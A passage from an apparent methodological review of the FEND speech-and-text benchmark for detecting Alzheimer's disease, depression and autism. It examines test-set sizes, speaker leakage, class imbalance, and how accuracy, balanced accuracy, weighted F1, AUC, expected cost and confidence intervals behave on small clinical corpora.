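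The depression labels in DAIC-WOZ seem to have changed since the 2016 challenge. On the validation set, the organisers' audio baseline found 85.7% of depressed participants, and 31.6% of the people it flagged were depressed. These percentages are consistent with 6 of 7 depressed participants and 6 of 19 flagged. The test results are consistent with 9 depressed people among 47. Later papers report 12 depressed people in the validation set and 14 in the test set. A score from the 2016 challenge and a later score on "the official partition" may therefore be based on different labels for several of the same participants.

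### The design of FEND

Dong and colleagues ran the same procedure on all thirteen corpora, using embeddings from fifteen frozen speech models and thirteen frozen text models. The text models range from 110 million to 8 billion parameters and include both specialised embedding models and general language models such as Llama. Some models were pre-trained mostly on English, some mostly on Chinese, and some on many languages.

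The team trained every classifier for 80 passes through the training data, with a learning rate of 0.001, weight decay of 0.00001 and dropout of 0.2. Weight decay and dropout are standard ways to keep a model from memorising its training data. The team also tested eight fusion methods that combine sound and text. Some relate the two streams moment by moment, and others merge a single summary of each. All eight used WavLM-Large for speech and E5-Large for text.

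Most corpora therefore have 36 scores, 28 from single models and eight from fusion. The fixed settings prevent anyone from tuning a classifier until it does well on the test set, but models can still be selected afterwards by their results. The researchers chose WavLM-Large and E5-Large for fusion because of their single-model results, which were test scores for the nine corpora without a validation set. The highest of 36 scores on a small test set will also tend to overstate how well the best model would do on new speakers.

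Self-made divisions can also put recordings of the same speaker in both the training and test sets. The paper reports that the team divided Pitt, MODMA, CMDC and ASDBank in a 7:3 ratio, but not whether it kept all of a person's recordings on the same side. This matters most for Pitt, which has 549 recordings of 292 people. If nobody had more than two recordings and the team divided the recordings at random, about two-thirds of the 165 test recordings would come from speakers who also appear in the training set. If a few people had many recordings each, that share would be somewhat lower.

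FEND's scores on Pitt show no clear sign of such leakage, since the best of them are below the best scores on ADReSS and ADReSSo, whose organisers controlled for repeated speakers. But Pitt probably also includes patients with milder impairment, who are harder to detect, so the lower scores don't rule out leakage.

### The best scores by condition

The table gives the highest weighted F1 for each corpus, in percent, among all the single models and fusion methods.

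| Corpus | Condition | Partition | Best weighted F1 | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt | Alzheimer's | Self-made | 84.3 | Fusion (LMF) |
| ADReSS | Alzheimer's | Official | 87.5 | Wav2vec 2.0 Large (speech) |
| ADReSSo | Alzheimer's | Official | 88.7 | RoBERTa-Large (text) |
| ADReSS-M | Alzheimer's or MCI | Official | 73.8 | Chinese HuBERT (speech) |
| TAUKADIAL | MCI | Official | 63.4 | E5-Base (text) |
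| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | Official | 74.5 | Fusion (GraphMFN) |
| E-DAIC | Depression | Official | 78.6 | Fusion (GraphMFN) |
| D-VLOG | Depression | Not stated | 93.1 | Fusion (Attention) |
| EATD | Depression | Official | 88.2 | E5-Large (text) |
| MODMA | Depression | Self-made | 83.4 | XLS-R (speech) |
| CMDC | Depression | Self-made | 100 | Seven speech models, two fusion methods |
| CPSD | Autism and other disorders | Official | 95.9 | WavLM-Large (speech) |
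| ASDBank | Autism | Self-made | 81.5 | WavLM-Large (speech) |

The perfect scores on CMDC come from 18 test recordings. Dong and colleagues mistakenly write in their text that WavLM-Large scored 84.5 on ADReSS. Their results table gives 81.2 for ADReSS and 84.5 for ADReSSo.

The researchers conclude that combining speech and text generally helps for Alzheimer's disease and depression, but the evidence is weak. On Pitt, the best fusion method beat the best single model by one recording out of 165, and on D-VLOG by one video out of 189. On ADReSS, they count fusion as better because it scored 85.4 and E5-Large scored 83.3, but Wav2vec 2.0 Large scored 87.5 from speech alone. They suspect that fusion methods often rely mainly on the stronger of the two inputs. In a separate experiment, two training techniques meant to counter this imbalance raised the scores on most corpora.

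The paper also concludes that text works better for Alzheimer's disease and speech works much better for autism. For Alzheimer's disease, text models averaged a weighted F1 of 73.4 and speech models 70.5, but the advantage varies by corpus. Averaged over the published scores for each corpus, text leads by almost nine points on ADReSSo, while speech leads by about two on the Greek test set.

The autism averages are 77.5 for speech, across both autism corpora, and 65.3 for text, on ASDBank only. The text average excludes CPSD because the children in it all repeat the same sentences, so their transcripts carry little information. On ASDBank alone, the fifteen speech models average 66.5, about one point more than the text models. Most of the apparent advantage of speech therefore comes from including CPSD, the easier corpus, only in the speech average.

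### From English to Greek

ADReSS-M was the hardest test of transfer across languages in FEND. All but eight of the training recordings are in English, and all the test recordings are in Greek. E5-Large, an English text model, reached a weighted F1 of 87.3 on ADReSSo but only 61.2 on ADReSS-M. Its multilingual counterpart, mE5-Large, reached 84.5 on ADReSSo and 72.3 on ADReSS-M.

Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that multilingual pre-training matters, which is plausible, since a model trained on very little Greek probably represents Greek transcripts poorly. But the two models differ by only five people, with E5-Large classifying 29 of the 46 Greek speakers correctly and mE5-Large 34. Multilingual models also did not always score higher than English ones. The English model E5-Base scored 69.4, while the multilingual mGTE-Base scored 62.4. On average, the three multilingual text models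 scored 67.7 and the nine English ones 61.6.

The fall in scores does not measure the effect of language alone, because the Greek speakers also described a different picture and the Greek files have a different audio format. The highest score came from a speech model pre-trained on Chinese, which suggests that factors other than familiarity with the test language also affect performance.

FEND's results on the official ADReSS-M partition can also be compared with those of the 2023 challenge. The best FEND system reached 73.9% accuracy, the same as the organisers' baseline, which used conventional acoustic features with age and sex. The top challenge entries ranged from 69% to 87%. Frozen foundation models with fixed settings therefore did not improve on the 2023 results, although models adapted to Greek might have.

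### Which recordings the scores come from

Readers can check the size of a test set from the accuracies a paper reports, because accuracy on n cases must be a multiple of 1/n. On 47 cases, for example, 31 correct answers give 66.0% and 32 give 68.1%, and no accuracy between these is possible.

FEND's accuracies for DAIC-WOZ fit the official validation set of 35 interviews, not the test set of 47. They include 62.9%, 65.7%, 68.6%, 71.4% and 74.3%, which correspond to 22, 23, 24, 25 and 26 correct answers out of 35. None of these percentages is possible with 47 interviews. Several systems in the table also have an accuracy of 65.7% and a balanced accuracy of 50.0%, the result of labelling everyone not depressed when 23 of 35 people are not. *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features* (2020) gives the same count for the validation set.

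The same reasoning applies to E-DAIC, although Dong and colleagues list 168 test interviews. Any accuracy that is possible with 56 cases is also possible with 168, because 168 is three times 56. But all of the published accuracies fit 56, which would be an unlikely coincidence if there were really 168 cases. The official validation and test sets both have 56 people, but their class sizes differ. According to Jouaiti and Ma, 44 people in the validation set are not depressed, compared with 39 in the test set. Systems that label everyone not depressed have a published accuracy of 78.6%, or 44 of 56, which matches the validation set. On the test set, they would score 69.6%.

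For six corpora (Pitt, ADReSS, ADReSSo, ADReSS-M, EATD and CMDC), the accuracies fit the test sets that the paper lists. For the other seven they do not:

| Corpus | Test cases listed | Cases that fit the accuracies | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | 47 | 35 | Official validation set |
| E-DAIC | 168 | 56 | Official validation set |
| TAUKADIAL | 121 | 120 | Miscount; the official test set has 120 recordings |
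| CPSD | 820 | 819 | Test set with one recording missing |
| D-VLOG | 212 | 189 | Unclear; some videos were unavailable |
| MODMA | 16 | 96 | Six results for each of 16 people |
| ASDBank | 26 | 38 | Unclear |

The class sizes suggest that the CPSD scores come from the test set, even though the validation set has 819 recordings, the same number as the scored set. One fusion method has a balanced accuracy of 50.0%, an accuracy of 66.2% and a weighted F1 of 52.7. A system that labels every child as typically developing would get all three scores if 542 of the 819 recordings came from typically developing children. The test set has 542 such recordings. The validation set has 543, which would give an accuracy of 66.3%.

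The MODMA scores are out of 96, which is six times 16. A fusion method that puts everyone in the same class has an accuracy of 56.2%, which matches both 54 of 96 and 9 of 16. The researchers may have cut each interview into six pieces or averaged six runs. Either way, the figures suggest that no person's material was in both the training and test sets, and that the scores are based on 16 people.

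The ASDBank figures are harder to explain. The paper lists 84 recordings, 58 for training and 26 for testing. If the test set really had 38, the two sets would total 96, so either the training set was smaller than stated, the corpus was larger, or some recordings were in both sets. Such an overlap would inflate the scores, and the published figures don't rule it out.

These inferences come from arithmetic on rounded percentages, and Dong and colleagues could confirm or refute them by releasing their predictions. The conclusion for DAIC-WOZ is still firm, because a test set of 47 cannot produce the published accuracies. FEND's DAIC-WOZ scores should therefore be compared only with other validation scores.

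### Why validation scores are so common

Like FEND, most of the DAIC-WOZ papers that Danylenko and Unold (2025) assessed in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning* report no result on a held-out test set. This practice began because AVEC kept the test labels hidden, so researchers without a challenge entry could score their models only on the validation set. In 2020, *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features* still described the class distribution of the test set as hidden. *Affect Recognition in Conversations Using Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of depressed people in the test set, so some researchers had the labels by then. But many validation scores had already been published, and anyone who wanted to compare a new model with them had to report a validation score too.

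Validation scores tend to be too high because researchers tune their models on the same data. FEND's fixed settings remove much of this advantage, so its DAIC-WOZ scores may be less inflated than those of a carefully tuned model. This makes the comparison unfair to FEND, since researchers who tuned their model on the same 35 people can report a higher score for that reason alone.

The validation and test sets also differ in makeup. In DAIC-WOZ, 34% of participants in the validation set are depressed, compared with 30% in the test set. In E-DAIC, the shares are 21% and 30%, and the validation set includes interviews run by a human controller, while the test set has none. A model that relies on how the controller steered the conversation could benefit from this on the validation set but not on the test set.

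### FEND's cross-corpus tests

Dong and colleagues also trained models on one corpus and tested them on another, using one fusion method for each condition. They describe the results for models trained on English corpora as strong, with weighted F1 scores mostly above 70 to 80. Models trained on MODMA did poorly on every other depression corpus, which they attribute to MODMA's different tasks and small size. Models trained on ADReSS-M did poorly on corpora in other languages.

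The published chart omits the autism results because transfer between CPSD and ASDBank was so weak. Differences in language, task and diagnosis could all have contributed to the poor transfer. The omission makes the chart look more favourable than the full set of experiments and leaves other researchers without a score to improve on.

For Alzheimer's disease, shared recordings could account for much of the success in English. The three all-English corpora are Pitt and two drawn from it, ADReSS and ADReSSo. If the team divided Pitt at random, about 70% of the ADReSS test recordings, or 34 of 48, would already be in the Pitt training set, though processed differently. The paper describes no step to remove them. FEND has no other all-English Alzheimer's corpus, so it does not test whether a model trained on one group of English-speaking patients works on another.

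How much the overlap raised the scores is unknown. A classifier that had fully memorised its training recordings would score close to 100 on any that reappeared in the test set, so a score near 80 between Pitt and ADReSS would be evidence against full memorisation. Repeated voices and descriptions could still have raised the score by a smaller amount, in addition to any advantage from using the same picture and the same clinic.

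The depression tests have a similar weakness. The official E-DAIC test set cannot contain any DAIC-WOZ interviews, because a person controlled the interviewer in all of the DAIC-WOZ sessions and in none of the E-DAIC test sessions. However, FEND's E-DAIC scores are consistent with testing on the validation set, which does include human-controlled sessions. If the cross-corpus tests used the same set, a model trained on DAIC-WOZ may have been tested on some of its own training interviews. D-VLOG has no known overlap with either corpus, so transfer between D-VLOG and the interview corpora is the only English result in FEND that shared recordings could not explain.

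## What accuracy, balanced accuracy and weighted F1 measure on small, unbalanced test sets

FEND reports accuracy, balanced accuracy and weighted F1 for every model. The three scores are nearly equal when a corpus has as many patients as controls. Most speakers in the depression corpora are not depressed, so one model's scores there can differ by 36 points, and which of two models scores higher can depend on the measure.

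### The formulas

Let TP, FN, FP and TN be the numbers of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. Then P = TP + FN is the number of people with the condition, N = TN + FP the number without it, and n = P + N the total.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / n |
| Sensitivity | TP / P |
| Specificity | TN / N |
| Balanced accuracy | (TP/P + TN/N) / 2 |
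| F1 of the class with the condition (F1₊) | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) |
| F1 of the class without it (F1₋) | 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) |
| Macro F1 | (F1₊ + F1₋) / 2 |
| Weighted F1 | (P × F1₊ + N × F1₋) / n |
| AUC | Share of the P × N pairs (one person from each class) in which the person with the condition has the higher risk score; ties count half |

The formula above gives the same number as the usual textbook definition of F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged people who have the condition) and recall (another name for sensitivity).

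The abbreviations WA and UA don't have fixed meanings. *A cross-corpus study on speech emotion recognition* (2022) uses them the opposite way round from Dong and colleagues. "Macro F1" also has two meanings. Some researchers average precision and recall over the classes and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) notes that the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Opitz checked 42 overview papers from SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, and found that fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their measure.

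### A rule that flags nobody

If a classifier gives every speaker the more common label, its accuracy is p, the share of speakers who have that label. Its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, because it labels everyone in one class correctly and no one in the other.

For the commoner class, precision is p and recall is 1, so F1 is 2p/(1 + p). For the rarer class, F1 is 0. Weighted F1 multiplies the F1 of the commoner class by p, and macro F1 halves it:

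weighted F1 = 2p² / (1 + p)  and  macro F1 = p / (1 + p).

These formulas reproduce, to the last reported decimal, three sets of scores that recur in FEND's depression results. The class sizes for DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC are those of the official validation sets, which FEND appears to have used for evaluation.

| Corpus | Not depressed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 | FEND systems with these scores |
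|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EATD | 68 of 79 | 86.1 | 50.0 | 79.6 | 46.3 | 16 of 36 |
| E-DAIC | 44 of 56 | 78.6 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 44.0 | 10 of 36 |
| DAIC-WOZ | 23 of 35 | 65.7 | 50.0 | 52.1 | 39.7 | 6 of 36 |

A model that gets 68 answers right on EATD and has a balanced accuracy of 50% must have found none of the 11 depressed people. If it had found k of them, its balanced accuracy would be ½ × (k/11 + (68 − k)/68), which equals 50% only when k is 0. So 32 of the 108 published results on these corpora come from systems that found no depressed people.

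A classifier trained to make few errors overall can easily learn this rule when one class is rare and hard to recognise. Schuller and colleagues tried to prevent this in their 2013 autism baseline by counting each recording of an atypically developing child twice during training.

When 86.1% of the speakers are not depressed, a model with 86.1% accuracy does no better than labelling every speaker as not depressed. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, therefore ask researchers to report the score of the best rule that ignores the input. They also suggest dividing the model's error rate by that rule's error rate, so that 1 means the model is no better than the rule. A model with 90% accuracy on data where 95% of cases belong to one class scores 2, because it makes twice as many errors as the rule.

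Weighted F1 should also be compared with a reference value, because the score from always predicting the majority class depends on the corpus. That score is 0.333 on a balanced test set and 0.796 on EATD. Jouaiti and Ma report only weighted F1, and their 18 depression scores range from 0.60 to 0.75. In their corpus, 209 of 275 people are not depressed. If their test group had the same mix, labelling everyone as not depressed would score 0.66, and eight of the 18 results are no higher than that.

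### Two models in opposite order

Accuracy and balanced accuracy together reveal how many people a model found, provided the classes differ in size. ExHuBERT, a speech model adapted to emotional speech, has an accuracy of 67.9% and a balanced accuracy of 64.4% on E-DAIC. With 56 people, that accuracy means 38 correct answers. Twice the balanced accuracy is sensitivity plus specificity, so

TP/12 + (38 − TP)/44 = 1.288,

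which gives TP = 7. The model found 7 of the 12 depressed people and wrongly flagged 13 of the other 44. The same calculation for HuBERT Base, a general speech model, gives 1 of 12 found and no false alarms.

| | HuBERT Base | ExHuBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed people found | 1 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| False alarms | 0 of 44 | 13 of 44 |
| Accuracy | **80.4** | 67.9 |
| Weighted F1 | **73.1** | 70.3 |
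| Balanced accuracy | 54.2 | **64.4** |
| Macro F1 | 52.1 | **60.6** |

On E-DAIC, HuBERT Base has higher accuracy and weighted F1 than ExHuBERT, although it missed 11 of the 12 people with depression. Five other systems in FEND have exactly the same scores as HuBERT Base. ExHuBERT has higher balanced accuracy and macro F1, although it made more mistakes than a rule that flags nobody.

The order changes because the measures weight the two kinds of error differently. Each correctly classified person adds 1.8 points to accuracy. In balanced accuracy, a depressed person adds 4.2 points and anyone else adds 1.1, so ExHuBERT gains 25 points for the six extra depressed people it found and loses 14.8 for its 13 false alarms. Weighted F1 is close to accuracy here because 79% of its weight goes to the F1 of the non-depressed class.

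The ranking also depends on which version of macro F1 a paper uses. With the alternative formula that Opitz describes, HuBERT Base scores 67.6 and ExHuBERT 62.4, which reverses the ranking again. HuBERT Base benefits because the only person it flagged as depressed was depressed, so its precision for that class is 100%.

Two models with the same accuracy can also differ greatly in usefulness. On EATD, HuBERT Base and Whisper Small (the encoder of a speech recogniser) both classified 68 of 79 people correctly. HuBERT Base identified none of the 11 depressed people, while Whisper Small identified five and wrongly flagged five people who were not depressed. Balanced accuracy is 50.0% for HuBERT Base and 69.1% for Whisper Small. Weighted F1 is 79.6 and 85.8 respectively, so it reflects a difference between the models that accuracy does not.

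Choosing a model by weighted F1 can still favour one that rarely flags anyone. E5-Large has the best score on EATD, 88.2, but it found only 4 of the 11 depressed people, with 1 false alarm. A fusion method called MFM scored 86.3 and found 6, with 6 false alarms. Which model is more useful depends on what happens to the people flagged.

### Balanced test sets

When P = N, accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and weighted F1 equals macro F1. Both F1 scores equal accuracy if the model makes as many false positives as false negatives, and are lower than accuracy otherwise.

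The ADReSS test set has 24 patients and 24 controls. For 35 of the 36 FEND systems, weighted F1 is within 0.7 points of accuracy. The exception is MFM, which put everyone in one class and scored 50.0 for accuracy, 50.0 for balanced accuracy and 33.3 for weighted F1.

These measures can be close even when a model does much better on one class than the other. A version of Wav2vec 2.0 pre-trained on Chinese has an accuracy of 68.8% and a weighted F1 of 68.1 on ADReSS. These scores are possible only if it classified 20 of 24 people correctly in one class and 13 of 24 in the other, but they don't show which class is which. The model may have missed 11 of 24 patients or wrongly flagged 11 of 24 healthy people, and those would be very different screening tests. Sensitivity and specificity would show which it was, and take no more space than the scores FEND reports.

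### Arguments over the measures

Accuracy has the simplest meaning of the three measures. It estimates the chance that a model is right about a randomly chosen person from the same mix of patients and controls. Its drawback is that it depends on that mix. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, warns that a model can be highly accurate on a rare condition and still have no clinical value.

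The ComParE speech challenges have used balanced accuracy since 2009, and *The ACM Multimedia 2023 Computational Paralinguistics Challenge* (2023) still called it more adequate than accuracy for unbalanced classes. With two classes, the chance level of balanced accuracy is always 50%, which makes a useless model easy to recognise.

Opitz argues more formally that balanced accuracy does not change with the proportion of patients if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. On the official E-DAIC test set, 17 of 56 people are depressed instead of 12. If HuBERT Base kept its sensitivity and specificity there, its expected accuracy would fall from 80.4% to 72.2% and its weighted F1 from 73.1 to about 63, but its balanced accuracy would still be 54.2%. This stability is useful in cross-corpus work, where the proportion of patients usually changes, although sensitivity and specificity may change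 too.

The main objection to balanced accuracy is that the makeup of the corpus determines how much each type of error counts. On E-DAIC, missing one depressed person lowers balanced accuracy as much as 3.7 false alarms (44/12). On EATD the figure is 6.2, and on ADReSS a missed patient counts the same as one false alarm. These ratios depend on recruitment and are unrelated to the harm each error does. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) write in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that sensitivity and specificity are almost never equally important in medicine.

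The case for weighted F1 is weaker. It takes both classes into account and penalises a one-class rule more than accuracy does, as the EATD example shows. But it has no simple interpretation, and Opitz found no clear reason to prefer it to accuracy. He also proves that it can rise when a misclassified case is added to the test set. For example, a model that flags all 40 people in a test set, of whom 10 are patients, has a weighted F1 of 10.0. If the test set gains an eleventh patient whom the model misses, the score rises to 10.5, because the class with the higher F1 now has more weight. On a fixed test set with two classes, however, turning a right answer into a wrong one always lowers weighted F1.

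Experts disagree about F1 in general. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, an orthopaedic reporting guideline, calls it particularly important for unbalanced data. Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures, and only F1 failed both of their main criteria. They object that it ignores true negatives and that its value changes if researchers swap the labels of the two classes. Both objections apply to the F1 of a single class, but not to macro or weighted F1, which include both classes. However, macro and weighted F1 still don't let researchers specify how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

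Dong and colleagues recommend that future researchers report all three measures. This is better than reporting only one, and on an unbalanced corpus it lets readers reconstruct the errors, as above. Opitz also recommends reporting more than one number, and suggests the sensitivity of each class when there are few classes. For a two-class screening test, these are sensitivity and specificity.

### Putting a price on each error

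Ferrer and colleagues recommend expected cost, which requires researchers to state how bad each error is. If a missed case is c times as bad as a false alarm, the total cost is c × FN + FP. Accuracy corresponds to c = 1 and balanced accuracy to c = N/P. Expected cost is already widely used in speaker verification, the task of confirming who is speaking, according to *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022).

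For the E-DAIC example, the costs are as follows, with the lowest in each row in bold:

| A missed case costs as much as | HuBERT Base | ExHuBERT | Flag everyone | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | **11** | 18 | 44 | 12 |
| 3 false alarms | 33 | **28** | 44 | 36 |
| 10 false alarms | 110 | 63 | **44** | 120 |

ExHuBERT is the best of the four options only if a missed case is between about 2.2 and 6.2 times as bad as a false alarm. Above that range, referring everyone for an interview would do less harm than using either model. None of FEND's scores shows this directly.

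The right value of c depends on what happens after a positive result. A false alarm does little harm if the next step is a short questionnaire, and more if it is a long specialist assessment. Researchers may not know the next step when they develop a model, but they can report costs for several values of c. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to measures for medical image analysis, recommends balanced accuracy when each class should contribute equally, and expected cost when researchers want to set the expected proportions of the classes themselves.

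Van Calster and colleagues recommend a related measure, net benefit, for models that output a risk. A doctor who acts when the risk is at least t accepts up to (1 − t)/t false positives for each true positive. At a threshold of 10%, that is nine. Net benefit subtracts the false positives at this exchange rate:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

For example, net benefit can be calculated for ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 women with a malignant tumour and 164 of the 460 with a benign one. Its net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894)/9 = 0.44. Giving all 894 women the more extensive surgery would have a net benefit of 0.43. The difference is equivalent to about 1.4 more correctly treated cancers per 100 women, with no additional unnecessary surgery.

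A model's net benefit must therefore be compared with that of the better default, treating everyone or treating no one. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (2026) builds this comparison into the measure by subtracting the higher of the two defaults' net benefits from the model's. A depression screening model that cannot beat both defaults at a given threshold has no use there, whatever its accuracy.

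### AUC and thresholds that do not transfer

HuBERT Base and ExHuBERT may differ mainly in how readily they flag people. On E-DAIC, HuBERT Base flagged one person and ExHuBERT flagged 20. With a lower threshold, HuBERT Base might have matched ExHuBERT. AUC would help to test this because it depends only on how a model ranks people, but FEND does not report it.

Van Calster and colleagues include AUC in their core set for this reason. AUC measures how well the risk scores separate the classes, which does not depend on the proportion of patients, so they reject the common claim that it is misleading when a condition is rare. But they also state that no value of AUC proves a model useful.

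A model can have a perfect AUC on a new corpus and still classify people no better than chance at its original threshold. Suppose that in the training corpus patients score between 0.6 and 0.9 and controls between 0.1 and 0.4, so the developers set the threshold at 0.5. In a second corpus, a noisier microphone raises all the scores, to between 0.80 and 0.95 for patients and between 0.60 and 0.75 for controls. Every patient still scores higher than every control, so the AUC is 1. But everyone scores above 0.5, so the model flags all the controls as well as all the patients, giving a specificity of 0% and a balanced accuracy of 50%.

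A threshold of 0.78 would separate the groups perfectly, but developers could choose it reliably only with labelled recordings from the second corpus. If they used the test recordings to choose it, they would be tuning on the test set. This is why Ferrer and colleagues consider AUC unsuitable for a system that must give a yes-or-no answer. Such a system makes its decisions at one fixed threshold, whereas AUC is calculated across all thresholds.

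The best threshold can change with the proportion of patients, even if the voices and microphones stay the same. A model trained on equal numbers of patients and controls might correctly estimate a speaker's risk at 50%. In a group where one person in ten is a patient, the same speech would indicate a risk of 10%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the general rule that the best threshold depends on both the proportion of patients and how serious false positives and false negatives are.

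The models in these examples are poorly calibrated. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the people it gives a risk score of 0.3 have the condition. AUC does not measure calibration. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's risks by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the threshold for extensive surgery. The real ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in their data but underestimated risk, with 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted.

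Correcting ADNEX's risk estimates worsened most summary classification measures, such as accuracy and F1, at the 10% threshold. The corrected model flagged more women, which raised sensitivity and lowered specificity. That was the right change if missing a cancer is nine times as bad as unnecessary surgery, but accuracy counts the two errors equally.

Their full recommendation is AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the risk scores in each class. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps all four. Ferrer and colleagues are more sceptical of calibration measures, because a model that gives everyone the average risk is perfectly calibrated but useless. They prefer scores that reflect both how informative and how well calibrated a model is, such as the Brier score,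 which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0).

Researchers need to report both AUC and balanced accuracy in cross-corpus tests to show whether a new threshold would help. If AUC stays high on a new corpus but balanced accuracy falls sharply, the model still ranks people well and needs a new threshold. If both fall sharply, a new threshold will not help.

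### How far chance can move a score

WavLM-Large classified 39 of the 48 ADReSS test recordings correctly, or 81.2%. Its accuracy on all similar speakers could be well above or below that. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed share q among n independent cases, its ends are

[q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 39 of 48, this gives 68% to 90%. The best score on ADReSS, 42 of 48, has an interval of 75% to 94%.

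The perfect scores on CMDC are imprecise estimates of accuracy because they come from only 18 recordings. A model with a true accuracy of 81.5% would classify all 18 correctly about one time in 40, so the 95% confidence interval for accuracy starts near 81%.

Sensitivity is even less certain, because it depends only on the people who have the condition. ExHuBERT identified 7 of the 12 depressed people in E-DAIC, which gives an interval of 32% to 81%. Whisper Small identified 5 of 11 in EATD, which gives 21% to 72%. Balanced accuracy is also less certain than accuracy because it includes sensitivity. For ExHuBERT, its margin of error is about plus or minus 15 points, compared with 12 for accuracy. AUC is imprecise on such small test sets too. With 12 depressed people and 44 others, an AUC of 0.70 has an interval of about 0.52 to 0.88, using a standard approximation.

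Van Calster and colleagues cite early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller class. None of FEND's test sets has 100 different people in its smaller class. CPSD has enough recordings, but the whole corpus includes only 35 atypically developing children.

Treating repeated recordings of the same person as independent makes the intervals too narrow. The best accuracy on TAUKADIAL is 64.2% of 120 recordings, three from each of 40 people. The interval is 55% to 72% if the recordings are independent. In the extreme case where a model is either right or wrong about all three recordings of a person, the interval is 49% to 77%, which includes chance level.

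Ferrer and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for such data. A computer draws a new test set of the same size from the original one, with replacement, so some people appear several times and others not at all. It recalculates the score, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results. When people have several recordings, it must draw people rather than individual recordings, keeping each person's recordings together. The method works for any of the measures, but it cannot compensate for having only 11 or 12 depressed speakers in the test set.

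This interval accounts only for variation from the choice of test speakers. A classifier's score can also change if it is retrained from a different random starting point or on different speakers. Ferrer and colleagues advise also repeating the training when comparing methods, not just two finished systems. FEND reports one score per model and corpus, without a range.

### Comparing two models on the same people

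Overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equally good. When both models have classified the same people, a paired comparison is more precise because an unusually difficult speaker affects both. Let b be the number of people whom only model A classifies correctly, and c the number whom only model B does. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, where n is the number of people tested, so only people on whom the models disagree contribute to the difference. McNemar's test is based on the fact that, if the models are equally accurate, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one.

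On ADReSS, Wav2vec 2.0 Large classified 42 recordings correctly and WavLM-Large 39. FEND does not publish the individual predictions, but these totals mean the models disagreed on at least three people and at most 15. If they disagreed on three, Wav2vec 2.0 was right about all of them, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 25% of the time. If they disagreed on 15, Wav2vec 2.0 was right about nine and WavLM about six, and the probability is 61%. Either way, the test gives no good evidence that Wav2vec 2.0 is better.

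A difference in accuracy between two models tested on the same people can be significant at the usual 5% level only if one model classifies at least six more people correctly. If the models were equally accurate, six disagreements would all favour the same model 3.1% of the time, and five would do so 6.3% of the time. The smallest gap in accuracy that could be significant is therefore 12.5 percentage points on ADReSS, 17 on the 35 DAIC-WOZ interviews and 33 on CMDC. The gap must be larger if each model is right about some people whom the other gets wrong. Many of the differences between leading models in this field amount to two or three people.

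The E-DAIC example allows a nearly complete paired test, because HuBERT Base made no false alarms. All 13 of ExHuBERT's false alarms are therefore disagreements in favour of HuBERT Base. Among the 12 depressed people, the disagreements split either six to none or seven to one in favour of ExHuBERT. A difference in accuracy at least as large as HuBERT Base's lead would arise by chance 17% to 19% of the time. ExHuBERT leads by 10 points in balanced accuracy, but even the narrowest possible 95% interval runs from about −5 to 26 points. The choice of measure therefore changes which model scores higher, but the data cannot establish that either model is better on either measure. They do show that ExHuBERT raises more false alarms, since a 13-to-0 split has a 1 in 4,096 probability of arising by chance.

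Ferrer and colleagues recommend a bootstrap interval for the difference in performance between two models, which also works for balanced accuracy, F1 and AUC. To compute it, researchers need both models' predictions for each person. Publishing anonymous predictions and labels would let later teams make paired comparisons without rerunning the older model.

### Averages over corpora

Dong and colleagues also average each model's scores over all the corpora for a condition, giving every corpus equal weight. One recording in CMDC therefore affects a model's average accuracy for depression about ten times as much as one video in D-VLOG. WavLM-Large has an average weighted F1 of 81.2 for depression, while mGTE-Base, a multilingual text model, has 80.3. WavLM-Large's lead comes from two of CMDC's 18 recordings. Without CMDC, mGTE-Base leads by 78.6 to 77.5.

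Averaging across corpora can also hide complete failure on some of them. Data2vec Base, another speech model, never flagged anyone on DAIC-WOZ, E-DAIC or EATD, yet over the six depression corpora its average accuracy is 76.9% and its average weighted F1 is 72.0. Its average balanced accuracy is lower, at 63.6%, but doesn't reveal the failure either, because it combines three results at chance level with three much better ones.

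Averaging scores across corpora can hide opposite results. For depression, text models lead speech models by about 11 points of weighted F1 on D-VLOG's video blogs but trail them by about 12 on CMDC's Chinese interviews. Their averages are almost equal, at 76.7 for text and 76.6 for speech, so a reader who sees only the averages would miss the useful question of why the two corpora give such different results.

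For Alzheimer's disease, an average over the five corpora counts some people more than once, because Pitt, ADReSS and ADReSSo share speakers. A model that happens to suit those speakers scores higher on three of the five corpora. Van Calster and colleagues warn against comparing models on scores from different populations, and suggest using meta-analysis to measure how much performance varies between places. Meta-analysis also estimates mean performance, giving more weight to precise results. It needs independent groups of speakers, so researchers would first have to combine or drop the overlapping corpora.

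## Experiments that change only how the data are divided

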